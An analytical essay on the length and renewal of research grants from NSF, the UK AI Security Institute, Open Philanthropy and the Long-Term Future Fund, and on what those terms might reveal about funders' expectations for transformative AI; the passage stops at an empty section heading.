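$$A_2=A_1\left(\frac{D_1}{D_2}\right)^{(1-\gamma)/\gamma}$$

The answers gave $\gamma\approx 0.77$, which makes the exponent about 0.30. The first grant averaged $782,000 over 3.5 years. By this formula, the average professor would value about $725,000 over 4.5 years just as much, so the extra year is worth about $57,000, or 7% of the grant. When Myers and Tham left out the tenth of professors most willing to give up money for time, the value of the extra year fell to about $34,000.

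For the median grant of $300,000 over three years, the formula implies that a fourth year is worth about $25,000 to the researcher. A funder offering two years instead of three would have to raise the total by about 13%, to $339,000, to leave the researcher equally satisfied. Funders can therefore shorten a grant by a third fairly cheaply, at least when the recipients are professors. If most funders keep to three years anyway, resistance from recipients is probably not the main reason.

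Independent AI safety researchers may value longer grants more than professors do. Myers and Tham predicted that people who can easily raise money elsewhere would care less about a grant's length, and the survey supports this. A professor whose grant ends still has a salary and can apply to several agencies, but someone whose whole income comes from one grant may have only a few possible funders, and would presumably want more than a 13% increase to give up a year.

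Funders seem more willing than researchers to trade money for time. In 2015 one of NIH's institutes introduced awards that lasted about 30% longer than its usual grants but reduced researchers' total funding by 10–20%. Some scientists welcomed the stability, while others feared having to lay people off. Myers and Tham also tried to infer the preferences of all funders from the mix of grants in their database, and estimated a $\gamma$ of about 0.4, well below the researchers' 0.77. They think this makes sense because annual budgets limit funders far more than time horizons do. The estimate is rough because it treats hundreds of funders as a single monopolist. If it is right, many funders lengthen grants because extra years put little strain on their annual budgets, so a long grant is better evidence of a tight budget than of patience.

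### Why some science funders prefer longer grants

A few funders deliberately give grants for well over three years. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) extended its appointments from five years to seven, explaining that "seven years of stable support allows them to take more risk" (quoted in Tham and Myers's 2023 conference slides). The slides also quote Wellcome, a British medical research foundation that offers longer grants partly to encourage bold projects, and NIH, which was trying out longer grants. Under NSF's budget request for 2027, its Metascience Unit, which studies how best to fund research, would explore longer grants "to encourage intellectual risk taking" alongside a flexible kind of fast grant.

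The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compared the careers of HHMI investigators with those of leading biomedical scientists who had NIH grants. HHMI tolerates early failure, and its awards are larger than NIH's, last longer and come with fewer conditions. The HHMI investigators published more highly cited papers, but also more that were hardly cited, and they changed research direction more often. One would expect this pattern from people who take more risks.

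The extra years may not have caused the difference. HHMI investigators also received more money and more freedom, and comparing the two groups cannot separate the effects of the three. HHMI also selects its investigators for their promise, so the result depends on how well the economists matched them with equally promising NIH-funded scientists. Myers and Tham's survey suggests that grant length does contribute, but only for people with secure jobs. This is consistent with the earlier study, whose subjects were elite scientists who mostly had tenure or could expect it.

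Several large funders believe that longer grants work, and this belief affects their contracts. This makes it harder to infer a funder's AI timelines from the length of its grants, because a funder can choose a long term to encourage risk-taking without having thought about AI. Otherwise, the length of HHMI's appointments would be fairly informative. Under the constant-hazard model, a funder with a median timeline of three years should expect only half of a seven-year term to pass before transformative AI arrives, compared with 89% for a funder whose median is twenty years. But few grants are that long, and those that are tend to come from funders like HHMI that have reasons unrelated to AI for choosing long terms.

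### Programmes for AI safety

The grant terms of dedicated AI safety programmes are better evidence of funders' time horizons than averages for all of science, because the people who design these programmes have at least had to think about future AI systems. One American and one British public body have published detailed terms for such programmes.

NSF opened its programme in February 2023 together with Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called. According to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the programme was to spend $20 million over two years on ways to design AI systems that can be shown to be safe. Foundation Projects could last up to three years. Synergy Projects, which were larger and had to include experiments on an actual system, could last up to four. NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects in the first round, as Mallon reported for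 a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. NSF closed the programme after a second deadline in January 2024.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and funds outside research. Its first large grant scheme, in 2024, concerned "systemic" safety, which means protecting the infrastructure and institutions that use AI rather than changing the models themselves. *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, an announcement reposted by C2D3, a data science centre at the University of Cambridge, describes seed grants of £200,000 for 12 months, with more substantial awards planned for later rounds.

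AISI then launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on keeping AI systems under human control and making them behave as people intend. It had planned to spend £15 million, but by the end of the first round over £27 million had gone to more than 60 projects, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), AISI's answers to applicants, recommended 4 to 6 months for projects that AISI funded directly and 6 to 24 months for the programme in general, though neither was a strict limit.

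| Programme | Years of calls | Recommended term | Maximum term | Open in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, Foundation | 2023–24 | None given | 3 years | No |
| NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, Synergy | 2023–24 | None given | 4 years | No |
| AISI systemic safety, seed grants | 2024 | 12 months | 12 months | No |
| Alignment Project, funded directly by AISI | 2025 | 4–6 months | No strict limit | No |
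| Alignment Project in general | 2025 | 6–24 months | No strict limit | No |

Every call in the table has closed, but some of the grants continue. A four-year Synergy Project from NSF's second round could run into 2028, and a two-year Alignment Project grant could run until about the end of 2027. AISI thought it was unlikely to run another programme like the Alignment Project in 2026, but expected to offer more academic grants.

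The length of a programme's grants does not show how long the programme itself will last. NSF offered researchers up to four years of funding but held only two competitions. A laboratory whose safety grant ends in 2027 will have to seek its next one from another NSF programme, and a doctoral student who joined the field in 2024 could not have counted on the programme still existing when they graduated.

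The Alignment Project also shows why it can be hard to attribute a grant term to one funder. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, Canada's AI safety institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public agency for ambitious research, and AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says each backer may assess applications by its own criteria. The recommended range of 6 to 24 months therefore covers the preferences of governments, philanthropies and companies, and outsiders cannot infer from it how far ahead Schmidt Sciences or ARIA looks.

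### Are safety grants shorter than ordinary ones?

NSF's safety programme allowed projects at least as long as the small projects in its main computer science programmes, which offer up to $600,000 for up to three years. In the safety programme, a Foundation Project could also last up to three years, and a Synergy Project up to four. Both limits are close to the agency's overall average of 3.1 years, although a maximum and an average are not quite comparable, since some projects ask for less than the maximum.

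It is more surprising that Open Philanthropy also funded three- and four-year university grants on NSF's pattern, because it cared about transformative AI far more than NSF did. It may have had a fairly long timeline in early 2023, or it may have accepted NSF's usual terms to bring a large public agency into the field, but the grant terms alone can't show which.

AISI's grants are much shorter than the American norm. Its seed grants are a third as long as the three-year median in Myers and Tham's data, and the projects it recommended funding directly are at most a sixth as long. AISI works only on AI safety, so it has no grants in other fields to compare these with.

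Some of AISI's explanations of its funding sound like those of a funder with a short timeline, but they don't establish that it has one. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* argues for starting research "now before more advanced AI models are developed and deployed", which is a reason to begin early but has no bearing on when a grant should end. AISI's *Grants*, its general page on funding, describes programmes designed for "adaptability in an era of rapidly evolving technology". This does favour short terms, but a funder can expect AI to change quickly every year and still think that transformative AI is decades away.

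Only an extremely short timeline could justify grants of 4 to 6 months on its own. In the constant-hazard model, a funder with a median timeline of three years expects 80% of a two-year grant to pass before transformative AI arrives, and one with a median of one year expects 54%. The funder with the one-year median would lose something by signing two-year contracts, but with half-year contracts it would constantly be handling renewals.

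A more ordinary explanation is that a one-year grant may well be the first stage of a ten-year plan. AISI presented its systemic safety grants as exploratory and planned larger ones to follow. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024), a review of the economics of grantmaking, recommends this kind of staging as a way to use research money more productively.

Government budgets may explain the even shorter terms in the Alignment Project. AISI recommends shorter projects when it pays directly than when other backers do. It gives no reason, but having to spend the money by the end of the UK's financial year would account for the difference. AISI promised decisions by 19 November 2025, a little over four months before the financial year ends on 31 March. It also told applicants they could ask to start in March 2026 if they needed to fit in with the next financial year.

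### Terms that say more than the length

Other conditions of the Alignment Project give more evidence of its time horizon. AISI wanted projects to begin within about two weeks of a signed agreement. An applicant at an online briefing objected that this left no time to hire anyone, and that any delay would use up part of a short project. AISI answered that applicants could include recruitment in their timetable. It also said it would not reject a strong proposal for this reason alone, but a quick start still favours existing teams.

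The programme also did little to create new researchers. Its money could pay doctoral students for work on a project, but AISI did not intend it to cover a full four-year doctorate. AISI would not pay for training, because teams should already have the skills they need, or for equipment meant mainly for use after the project. These rules are better evidence of a short timeline than the length of the grants, because they favour direct research over training. But they would fit a one-off programme with a fixed budget almost as well, since such a programme could not promise a student four years of support, whatever its managers expected of AI.

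When an applicant asked how AISI would weigh projects with immediate effects against those with longer-term effects, AISI replied that it would consider both and favoured neither. A six-month grant could therefore have paid for theoretical work that might not matter for ten years.

Variation within a single funder is perhaps the best reason for caution about inferring time horizons from grant length. While NSF was offering three or four years for safety projects, it was also inviting proposals for research institutes that would last four or five. According to NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes*, each institute would receive $16 million to $20 million. The Simons Foundation, a science philanthropy, agreed to split the cost of up to two of them equally with NSF over five years. NSF's beliefs about AI did not change between the two calls. An institute needs longer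 than a project because it has to hire staff and build a programme of work.

The same pattern appears across the other funders. HHMI supports individual scientists for seven years, NSF supports projects for about three, and AISI's exploratory grants lasted one. If one funder mostly funds fellowships and another mostly funds pilot projects, their average terms will differ by years even if they agree about when transformative AI will arrive. Comparisons of grant length should therefore be between awards of the same type, such as projects with projects or institutes with institutes. The closest match among the programmes here is between NSF's safety projects and its ordinary computer science projects. The maximum length for the safety projects is either the same or up to one year longer.

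## How long do effective-altruist funders commit money for?

Effective-altruist funders usually commit money for less than three years, the normal term in American science. Their calls for AI safety projects mostly offer funding for six months to two years, and a typical stipend for an individual researcher lasts about six months. These figures cover only part of the money, because many of the funders' larger grants have no published term.

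### Coefficient Giving's calls

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for technical safety research. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, on grants of $50,000 to $5 million (*A Call for AI Safety Research*, 2025).

The call offered five types of grant but gave a length only for single projects, which would cover salaries and research expenses and typically last six months to two years. The other four types were research expenses on their own, start-up money for a new academic laboratory, general support for an existing research organisation, and money to found a new one. Some of these probably last longer than a project. A new laboratory, for example, needs money for doctoral students who will stay for years. "Up to two years" may therefore be too short for grants other than projects.

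Coefficient Giving uses short first grants for AI governance work as a trial period, much like AISI's seed grants. In its later *Request for Proposals*, which closed on 25 January 2026, the usual first grant to a project or organisation is $200,000 to $2 million a year for one to two years. The funder would then consider a renewal, possibly a larger one, once it had more evidence of success. If the evidence came early, it might add money before the first grant ended.

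| Call | What the money pays for | Stated term | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety, 2025 | A single project | 6 months to 2 years | $50,000 to $5 million |
| Technical safety, 2025 | A new academic laboratory | None | $50,000 to $5 million |
| Technical safety, 2025 | A research organisation's general costs | None | $50,000 to $5 million |
| AI governance, closed January 2026 | A first grant to a project or organisation | 1 to 2 years | $200,000 to $2 million a year |
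| AI for forecasting and reasoning | A project | 6 months to 2 years | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Capacity building for AI risks | Individuals and organisations | Often several years | About $300,000 on average |

The last two rows come from Coefficient Giving's forecasting team and UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, a notice about the capacity-building programme. That programme offers everything from small grants for individuals to multi-year grants for organisations. Two years therefore looks like a common upper limit for a project, but not for everything the funder supports.

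The two main calls also include how far ahead the funder was looking, which is rare in such documents. In the governance call, Coefficient Giving warned that AI could "soon" (for example, in the next 15 years) cause catastrophic harm. In the technical call, Open Philanthropy thought it prudent to prepare for the chance that AI could do most of the tasks of today's knowledge workers within a few years. But it also wanted fundamental research that might help to control AI far more capable than people. It acknowledged that such research often takes many years or decades to produce usable techniques, but thought there might be enough time.

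In the constant-hazard model, results due in ten years have a 10% chance of arriving in time if the median timeline is three years, and a 71% chance if it is twenty. Willingness to pay for such slow work therefore suggests a longer horizon. The evidence is weak, though, because most of the topics that Open Philanthropy marked as favourites were experiments on current language models. The funder set a high bar for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems.

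### Six months at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) published short descriptions of most of its grants, and many include a period, such as "6-month stipend", so its grant terms can be measured directly. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fund paid out 141 grants worth $5.36 million over those eleven months. The report's appendix lists 122 of them. Of the other 19, thirteen are missing because the recipients asked the fund not to report them publicly, and six are discussed separately as highlights. The report warns that the highlights are probably unrepresentative, which is a reason to leave them out when measuring grant terms.

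Anyone can repeat the count below by applying these rules to the 122 rows:

- Record a term only if the description gives a number of weeks, months or years for the work, study or support that the grant pays for.
- Convert years to months and round weeks to the nearest month.
- Count part-time work by the calendar, so that a year of half-time research is twelve months.
- If no number appears, leave the term blank, even if the grant pays for something of fairly predictable length, such as a master's degree.

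| Stated term | Number of grants |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 months | 6 |
| 3 months | 10 |
| 4 or 5 months | 20 |
| 6 months | 30 |
| 9 months | 1 |
| 12 months | 14 |
| No term stated | 41 |

About two thirds of the descriptions (81 of 122) give a term. The median term is six months and the mean is 5.9. The middle half of the terms lie between four and six months. The full range is one to twelve months, so none of the 81 grants is a multi-year award. Larger grants tend to last longer, so the mean weighted by grant value is higher, at 7.7 months.

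The 41 grants with no listed duration cannot change the median much. If they all lasted longer than a year, the median for the whole table would still be six months, and if they all lasted three months or less, it would be four. They could change the mean more, since 41 three-year grants would raise it to 16 months, but they are unlikely to be that long. The fund's public grants database describes many of the same grants in different words and gives a period for at least ten of the 41. Adding those ten changes neither the median nor the mean.

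Some of these terms follow another organisation's timetable. Six of the eighteen four-month grants continue work from MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors for a few weeks. Two of the twelve-month grants each pay for one year of a doctorate, one at Oxford and one at the University of Waterloo. A doctorate takes several years, so the length of these two grants doesn't show how long the training they support lasts.

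The fund's earlier reports include some longer grants. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers 327 grants from the sixteen months before the sample begins, and seven of the public descriptions name a period of more than a year. These grants include two years of research on the risks of large AI models, 25 months of work on a dissertation, and half of the researcher Vanessa Kosoy's stipend for two years. The longest provided $3,000 to keep a copy of a dataset of alignment research in the Arctic World Archive for five years. Multi-year grants were so rare even then that their absence from the later table may be due to chance.

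The rule about blanks can hide some of the longest commitments. The largest grant in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) is $250,000, or 15% of the money in that report, for a doctorate in computer science with a focus on AI safety. The fund also gave up to $200,000 for students and computing at a new AI safety laboratory in Cambridge. Neither entry gives a number of months, so both would count as blanks, even though a doctorate takes years.

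The fund also had to limit its grant terms for a short period, for reasons it did not explain. Linch, calebp and Habryka (2024), in *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*, invited applications until 15 February 2025 and expected to pay out most of the money by the end of April. In the comments, an applicant pointed out that the application page ruled out any grant ending after 31 August 2025. A grant starting in late April could have lasted only about four months. Four days before the deadline, one of the fund's managers replied that they had "just managed to lift that restriction". If the restriction had stayed, that round's grants would have been much shorter, and an outsider could easily have mistaken this for a change in the managers' AI timelines.

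### Grants with no stated term

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the amounts it recommends but not how long the money should last. The results of its 2025 round list 88 recommendations totaling $34.33 million. Each entry gives the recipient, the amount, the charity that receives the money and a purpose. Every purpose begins with "General support", and no entry has a start or end date.

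The date of the round does not determine when funding starts either. About $6 million had already gone out as speculation grants, which are advances paid before the round is complete. Another $9.7 million was in matching pledges, which the fund pays only as the recipient raises money from other donors, so the timing depends partly on how fast those donors give.

The researcher John Wentworth appears in the records of both funds, which illustrate the difference between them. The LTFF gave him $200,000 in January 2024 as a one-year stipend, one of several grants it made to him. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $258,000 for "research led by John Wentworth". If he spent that at the same rate, it would last about fifteen and a half months. But it might also pay for computing or a colleague, or he might combine it with other income. A duration calculated by dividing the amount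 by an assumed annual cost therefore depends as much on the assumption as on the grant.

With this many terms missing, any average for effective-altruist funders is unreliable. Combining the LTFF table with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list and ignoring every grant without a term gives a median of six months, but that covers only 8% of the money. Assuming instead that each of the 88 recommendations was meant to last one year gives a median of twelve months, and assuming two years gives 24. The median matches the assumed term because the 88 recommendations outnumber the 81 LTFF grants with a stated term.

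Two smaller sources have similar gaps. Manifund is a website where people post projects for donors to fund, and its *Long-Term Future Fund* page lists each project's title, subject tags and sum raised. One listing, which had raised $657, gives the project's length in events, as a pilot of four meetups for forecasters in Washington. A project that has raised only part of its budget may also end sooner than its organiser planned.

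Longview, which advises donors and makes grants from pooled donations, tells donors that the grantmakers for its Emerging Challenges Fund can act on urgent opportunities "within days". Such quick decisions may be a sign of urgency, but they don't show how long the support will last, since a funder could approve a five-year grant just as quickly.

### Stipends, projects and organisations

The LTFF's median term of six months is a sixth of the three-year median that Myers and Tham found for American research grants, but the two kinds of grant served different purposes. The grants Myers and Tham studied mostly paid for research by people with university posts, while an LTFF stipend often supported someone who was learning a new field, finishing a project or looking for a job.

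The fund's managers had reasons to keep such support short. In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2021 report, Adam Gleave wrote that he set a fairly high bar for long periods of independent research because it is hard to be productive in isolation. He still supported a year of research by a computer scientist who had regular mentoring and was looking for a permanent position. In the report by Bergal and colleagues, Thomas Larsen, another manager, recommended a grant for research on how AI systems make decisions but encouraged the recipient to apply to safety organisations, because he thought people generally get more done there. A manager who hopes a researcher will soon find a job has a good reason to offer six months instead of three years, whatever they believe about AI timelines.

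Timelines alone would hardly justify stipends this short, as with AISI's shortest grants. A funder whose median forecast for transformative AI is three years away expects 94% of a six-month grant to pass before it arrives, compared with 89% of a one-year grant, so the funder gains very little by halving the term.

Project grants allow a fairer comparison. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call expected projects to last up to two years, while NSF's small computer science projects can last up to three. That one-year gap is much smaller than the one between a stipend and a professor's grant, and some of it may come from who could apply. NSF mainly funds universities, where a project often has to fit around a student's degree. Open Philanthropy's call was also open to independent researchers and to non-profit organisations, which can hire an experienced engineer for nine months. Open Philanthropy had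 also helped pay for NSF's longer safety projects.

General support grants are the hardest to compare because they have no natural end. If an organisation spends $2 million a year, a $500,000 grant could be described as covering all of its costs for three months or a quarter of its costs for a year. Both descriptions are correct, but neither shows how long the funder expects to keep supporting the organisation.

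The kind of support an organisation receives can also change as it grows. Palisade Research, which demonstrates the dangerous capabilities of AI systems, received $98,000 from the LTFF in July 2023 for six months of its founder's stipend and other costs. Two years later, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.1 million in general support, including matching pledges, with no term. A database of grant lengths would include the first grant but omit the second, which was more than eleven times as large. If most funders record terms for small early grants but not for large later ones, the published terms will make funders as a group look more short-term than they are.

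### The LTFF's closure and its successor

The LTFF no longer makes new grants whose terms could be measured in the same way. Its managers announced its closure on 11 August 2026, the date EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) gives for the launch of its successor. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, mentions the fast pace of AI progress but gives mostly practical reasons. Other funders had begun to make many grants in the same areas, and the managers had other work they thought more valuable. Some of the grants he was keenest on, including grants to individuals instead of organisations, also created legal difficulties for the charity that housed the fund. A fund whose managers expected transformative AI in thirty years could have closed for the same practical reasons.

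The managers planned to direct up to three quarters of the remaining money, about $2.8 million, to existing applicants and other projects within the fund's scope. Most of this would go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method for combining evaluators' judgements. If Lightcone Commons also publishes its results without listing how long each grant lasts, much of the LTFF's last money will be missing from any data on grant length.

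The other quarter, about $0.9 million, was a seed grant for the new Transformative AI Fund, which makes early-stage grants to individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with a new project. EA Funds' donor page, *Transformative AI Fund*, lists a typical range of $10,000 to $150,000, with grants rarely exceeding $300,000, but no typical or maximum length. EA Funds said in its announcement that the fund does not expect to make grants above about $1 million for the foreseeable future, because larger funders already serve established organisations well.

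The new fund does have one short horizon, which depends on when donors will have money to give rather than on an AI timeline. Like Coefficient Giving, it expects new donors to enter the field soon, many of them made rich by AI, and worries that there are too few organisations to use their money. EA Funds cites Nan Ransohoff, who studied these expected donations and argues that the next 12 to 18 months will matter disproportionately for building those organisations in time.

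EA Funds plans to publish quarterly reports on the new fund's grants, with the first due before the end of 2026. It has promised breakdowns by cause area and grant size, among other things, but has not said whether the reports will include grant terms.

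## How do renewals change the picture?

A funder's support can last much longer than any single grant. Zhang and colleagues report that Logan Smith, an independent researcher who studies the inner workings of language models, received $40,000 from the LTFF every six months for two years. Each grant had a six-month term, so an outsider who looked only at grant terms would underestimate Smith's support spell, which includes the renewals, by a factor of four.

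A grant's term shows how far ahead the funder was willing to commit, but the support spell, which is how long the funder kept paying, can't be measured until the support ends.

### Expected support

Suppose that every grant has a term of $T$ years and that the funder renews it with the same probability $p$ each time. The recipient is certain of one term, has a chance $p$ of getting at least two, a chance $p^2$ of getting at least three, and so on. The average length of support is therefore

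$$E[S]=T\,(1+p+p^2+\dots)=\frac{T}{1-p}$$

Six-month grants with a renewal probability of 0.75 provide two years of support on average. Three-year grants with a renewal probability of 0.2 provide 3.75 years. The three-year grants are six times as long but provide less than twice as many years of support on average.

The two kinds of grant differ greatly in security, which these averages don't show. A quarter of recipients of six-month grants get nothing after the first six months and only 42% reach two years, while everyone with a three-year grant gets at least three years. The formula is also sensitive to errors in $p$ when renewal is likely. Raising $p$ from 0.75 to 0.9 lengthens the average support from two years to five.

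In practice, the chance of renewal changes over time. NIGMS (2015), the part of NIH that funds basic medical science, found that its R01 grants were more likely to be renewed the longer they had been active. The R01 is NIH's standard research project award and usually lasts four or five years. Established researchers won a first renewal for 30% of their new projects, but renewed 46% of all their projects, including long-running ones. Researchers with their first R01 renewed 36%.

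Selection alone could produce this pattern. Suppose half of a fund's recipients have a 90% chance of renewal each time and the other half have a 30% chance. At the first renewal, 60% succeed. Most of those who remain come from the 90% half, so 75% succeed at the second. If each grant lasts six months, recipients are funded for 2.9 years on average. An outsider who put the first renewal rate of 60% into the formula would estimate only 1.25 years.

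The chance of renewal can also fall, for instance when a project is finished or a researcher finds a job. Some of the researchers in the NIGMS analysis never applied for renewal. If half of a fund's recipients apply again and the fund accepts half of those, $p$ is 0.25, and recipients' decisions not to reapply lower it as much as the fund's rejections do.

### Telling renewals from other payments

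To estimate $p$, an outsider has to separate renewals from continuation payments, extensions and top-ups. NIH's records make this fairly easy because every application number begins with a digit for its type. NIH's guide to these numbers lists 1 for a new project, 2 for a renewal and 3 for a top-up during the current period. The data dictionary for RePORTER, NIH's public grants database, lists 5 for a continuation payment, under the name "non-competing continuation". It also gives "competing continuation" as another name for a renewal, so a search for "continuation" will find both.

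Counting continuation payments as renewals would greatly inflate the estimate. In fiscal year 2025, NIH's National Cancer Institute funded 148 renewals and 4,211 continuation payments, according to its *Number of RPG Awards*. The former NIGMS director Jeremy Berg writes in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* that NIH makes 98–99% of the continuation payments due. An outsider who mistook these payments for renewals of one-year grants would set $p=0.98$ and calculate an average support spell of 50 years.

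Effective-altruist funders record the same events less systematically:

| Event | NIH | Open Philanthropy | LTFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | Type 2 | A new page, usually mentioning earlier support | A new row |
| Continuation payment | Type 5 | Part of the grant's total | No separate row |
| Extension without new money | A later end date | Not visible | Not visible |
| Top-up | Type 3 | Can replace the old amount | Can be a new row |

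Top-ups vary the most. The LTFF considered giving an anonymous biosecurity researcher a one-year stipend, but the researcher found most of the money elsewhere. The fund paid the remaining $17,000 and listed it as a "top-up stipend", although it was not adding to an earlier grant of its own. Open Philanthropy notes on its page for a survey grant to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, that it updated the amount in March 2024, but it gives only the new figure, $345,000, so a reader cannot tell whether the grant grew or shrank.

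Renewals of equal size are easy to confuse with one another. Longterm Wiki's collection of grant records lists one of Smith's $40,000 grants as *6 month salary for further pursuing sparse autoencoders for automatic feature finding*. (Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, are a tool for finding interpretable patterns inside a language model.) An automatic check confirmed this entry because the recipient and amount matched a row in the LTFF's data. But that row, from the third quarter of 2024, is titled "6 month stipend for SAE-circuits" and is probably a different grant. Removing duplicates by recipient and amount would therefore shorten the recorded length of Smith's support.

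### How often public agencies renew

At the National Cancer Institute, renewal applications succeed far more often than new ones. In fiscal year 2025 the institute funded 32% of renewal applications (148 of 464) and 8% of new ones (950 of 11,243). The year before, the rates were 35% and 12%. The institute warns against comparing 2025 with earlier years, because it began paying for more grants in full up front. Everyone who applies for renewal has already won a grant once, so the gap doesn't necessarily show that the institute favors its existing grantees.

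NIH's overall success rate for research projects is a poor measure of renewal success because it combines renewals with new applications. The overall rate was 13.0% in fiscal year 2025, down from 18.5% a year earlier (NIH, 2026). At the National Cancer Institute, renewals made up only 4% of applications. NIH publishes separate tables for renewals, which are a better source for estimating $p$.

Renewal rates depend on how failed attempts are counted. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, put the success rate of R01 renewal applications at about 20% in a given year. The NIGMS rates are higher partly because NIGMS counted a grant as renewed even if the researcher succeeded only on a later attempt. The formula needs a per-grant rate like this, not a per-application rate. With a four-year term and the 36% rate for new researchers, it gives 6.25 years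 of support. A funder of six-month stipends would have to renew 92% of the time to match that.

NSF does not appear to publish a separate renewal rate. An older comparison of agencies by NCSES, NSF's statistics centre, lists a single success rate for all NSF research proposals, 21% in the latest year covered. Because NSF treats a renewal as a new award, an outsider would have to match researchers and topics across awards to estimate one. UK funders do not seem to publish a renewal rate either.

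### Following recipients from grant to grant

For effective-altruist funders, an outsider can trace individual recipients instead. Open Philanthropy lists six grants to AI Impacts, worth $1.51 million in total:

| Award date | Amount | Stated term | How Open Philanthropy describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | $32,000 | None | General support |
| June 2018 | $100,000 | 2 years | A renewal of the 2016 support |
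| November 2020 | $50,000 | None | "Follows" the 2018 support |
| June 2022 | $364,893 | None | "Follows" the 2020 support |
| After June 2022 | $345,000 | None | For a survey; "follows" the June 2022 support |
| 2023 | $620,000 | 2 years | "Follows" the June 2022 support |

Open Philanthropy (2016) began with a grant small enough to be a trial. By 2023, it was providing $310,000 a year, about six times the annual rate of the 2018 grant. If the last grant ran for its full term, the support lasted more than eight years, although no grant had a stated term longer than two years.

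It is less clear whether those years form one spell of support. Open Philanthropy's two-year grant from June 2018 should have run out around June 2020, and its next grant came five months after that. AI Impacts may have had money left or relied on other donors. Longterm Wiki lists eight further grants to AI Impacts between 2019 and 2023, worth about $1.57 million, and none of them matches a grant on Open Philanthropy's list. The gap in Open Philanthropy's support therefore need not have interrupted the work.

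Open Philanthropy's support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, grew much faster. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. A year later, it renewed the support with $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). An outsider who saw only the first grant would have badly underestimated how much Open Philanthropy was prepared to commit.

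A grant that "follows" earlier support is not always a renewal. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (November 2024)* reproduces the description of Open Philanthropy's three-year, $600,000 grant to GovAI, which studies how to govern AI. That grant "follows" support from the previous month, and Open Philanthropy made another grant to GovAI that same November. Because the grants were so close together, the later ones were probably additional support, so counting every "follows" as a renewal would inflate the renewal rate.

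Some new grants are meant to end the funder's relationship with the recipient. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,866,559 for the Center for AI Safety, which does research and advocacy on extreme risks from AI. This was an "exit grant" to cover about one year of operations, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023). It came six months after the previous grant, so it would look like a generous renewal in a database that left out grant titles. Exit grants belong in the support spell because the recipient still gets the money, but an estimate of $p$ should not count them as ordinary renewals.

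### What repeated short grants cost

Even when a funder renews a grant, the money can arrive late. Tham, Staudt and colleagues studied R01 grants that NIH renewed between 2005 and 2018, and found that over 20% had a funding gap of more than 30 days. In laboratories with only one R01, a gap made staff 3 percentage points (about 40%) more likely to drop out of US employment. The effect was largest for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. They found no effect on the employment of professors, or on staff in laboratories with several R01s. Gaps of more than 90 days had no larger effect than shorter ones.

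Laboratories also cut spending when a grant renewal is delayed. Tham (2023), in *Science, interrupted*, found that they spent 50% less from three months before the delay to a year after it, and over 90% less in the worst month.

An independent researcher on a stipend is in much the same position as a laboratory with one grant. Two years of six-month stipends require three renewals. If each renewal had a 20% chance of a gap, the researcher would have a 49% chance of at least one, whereas an R01 would need no renewal in that time. The LTFF may pay faster or slower than NIH, so this calculation only illustrates how the risk accumulates.

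Researchers also say that short grants change their work. In interviews and comments collected for *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, most who discussed the length of funding thought short grants endangered long-term research. They complained of pressure to produce "short term deliverables". One Dutch scientist disagreed, and thought the expectation of regular results made people work harder. These researchers were mostly talking about grants lasting a couple of years, which is several times as long as a typical LTFF stipend.

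Some recipients give up before a funder can turn them down. *Uncommon career advice* describes people who received grants a couple of times but did not reapply after bad experiences. They had contacted its author, who had written publicly about problems with AI safety funding, so they were probably unhappier than most. Still, Myers and Tham conclude from their surveys that grant design matters more for who seeks funding than for how recipients do their research. Six-month stipends may deter people with children or mortgages from ever applying, and renewal statistics would miss them.

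### Why a fund might accept those costs

In a question-and-answer session in December 2020, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund argued that short grants let a fund back people whom an employer would consider too risky. Firing people damages morale, so employers avoid candidates who might turn out very well or very badly. A fund can pay such a person to work independently for a while, and the results then help them find a job. The manager expected most grants not to lead to renewals, because many were for career changes or one-off projects.

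The fund also set a higher bar for renewals than for first grants. It would support projects that would probably fail, but would not continue funding them once they clearly had. When a grantee applied for renewal, the fund evaluated the earlier work in detail, which it lacked the resources to do for every small grant.

Suppose the fund has $480,000 and each researcher costs $40,000 for six months, as Smith did. It could support three people for two years each, or support six people for six months and then renew two of them for another eighteen months. If a third of applicants are excellent, and six months is long enough to identify them, the fund can expect to support one excellent researcher for two years under the first plan and two under the second.

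The gain disappears if six months is too short to judge the work, as it may be for theoretical research. The fund could also get much of the benefit without making people reapply, by awarding two years of funding with a review after six months and stopping only if the work had clearly failed. The recipient would then expect the money to continue, much as NIH researchers expect their continuation payments.

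### A short horizon or regular checks?

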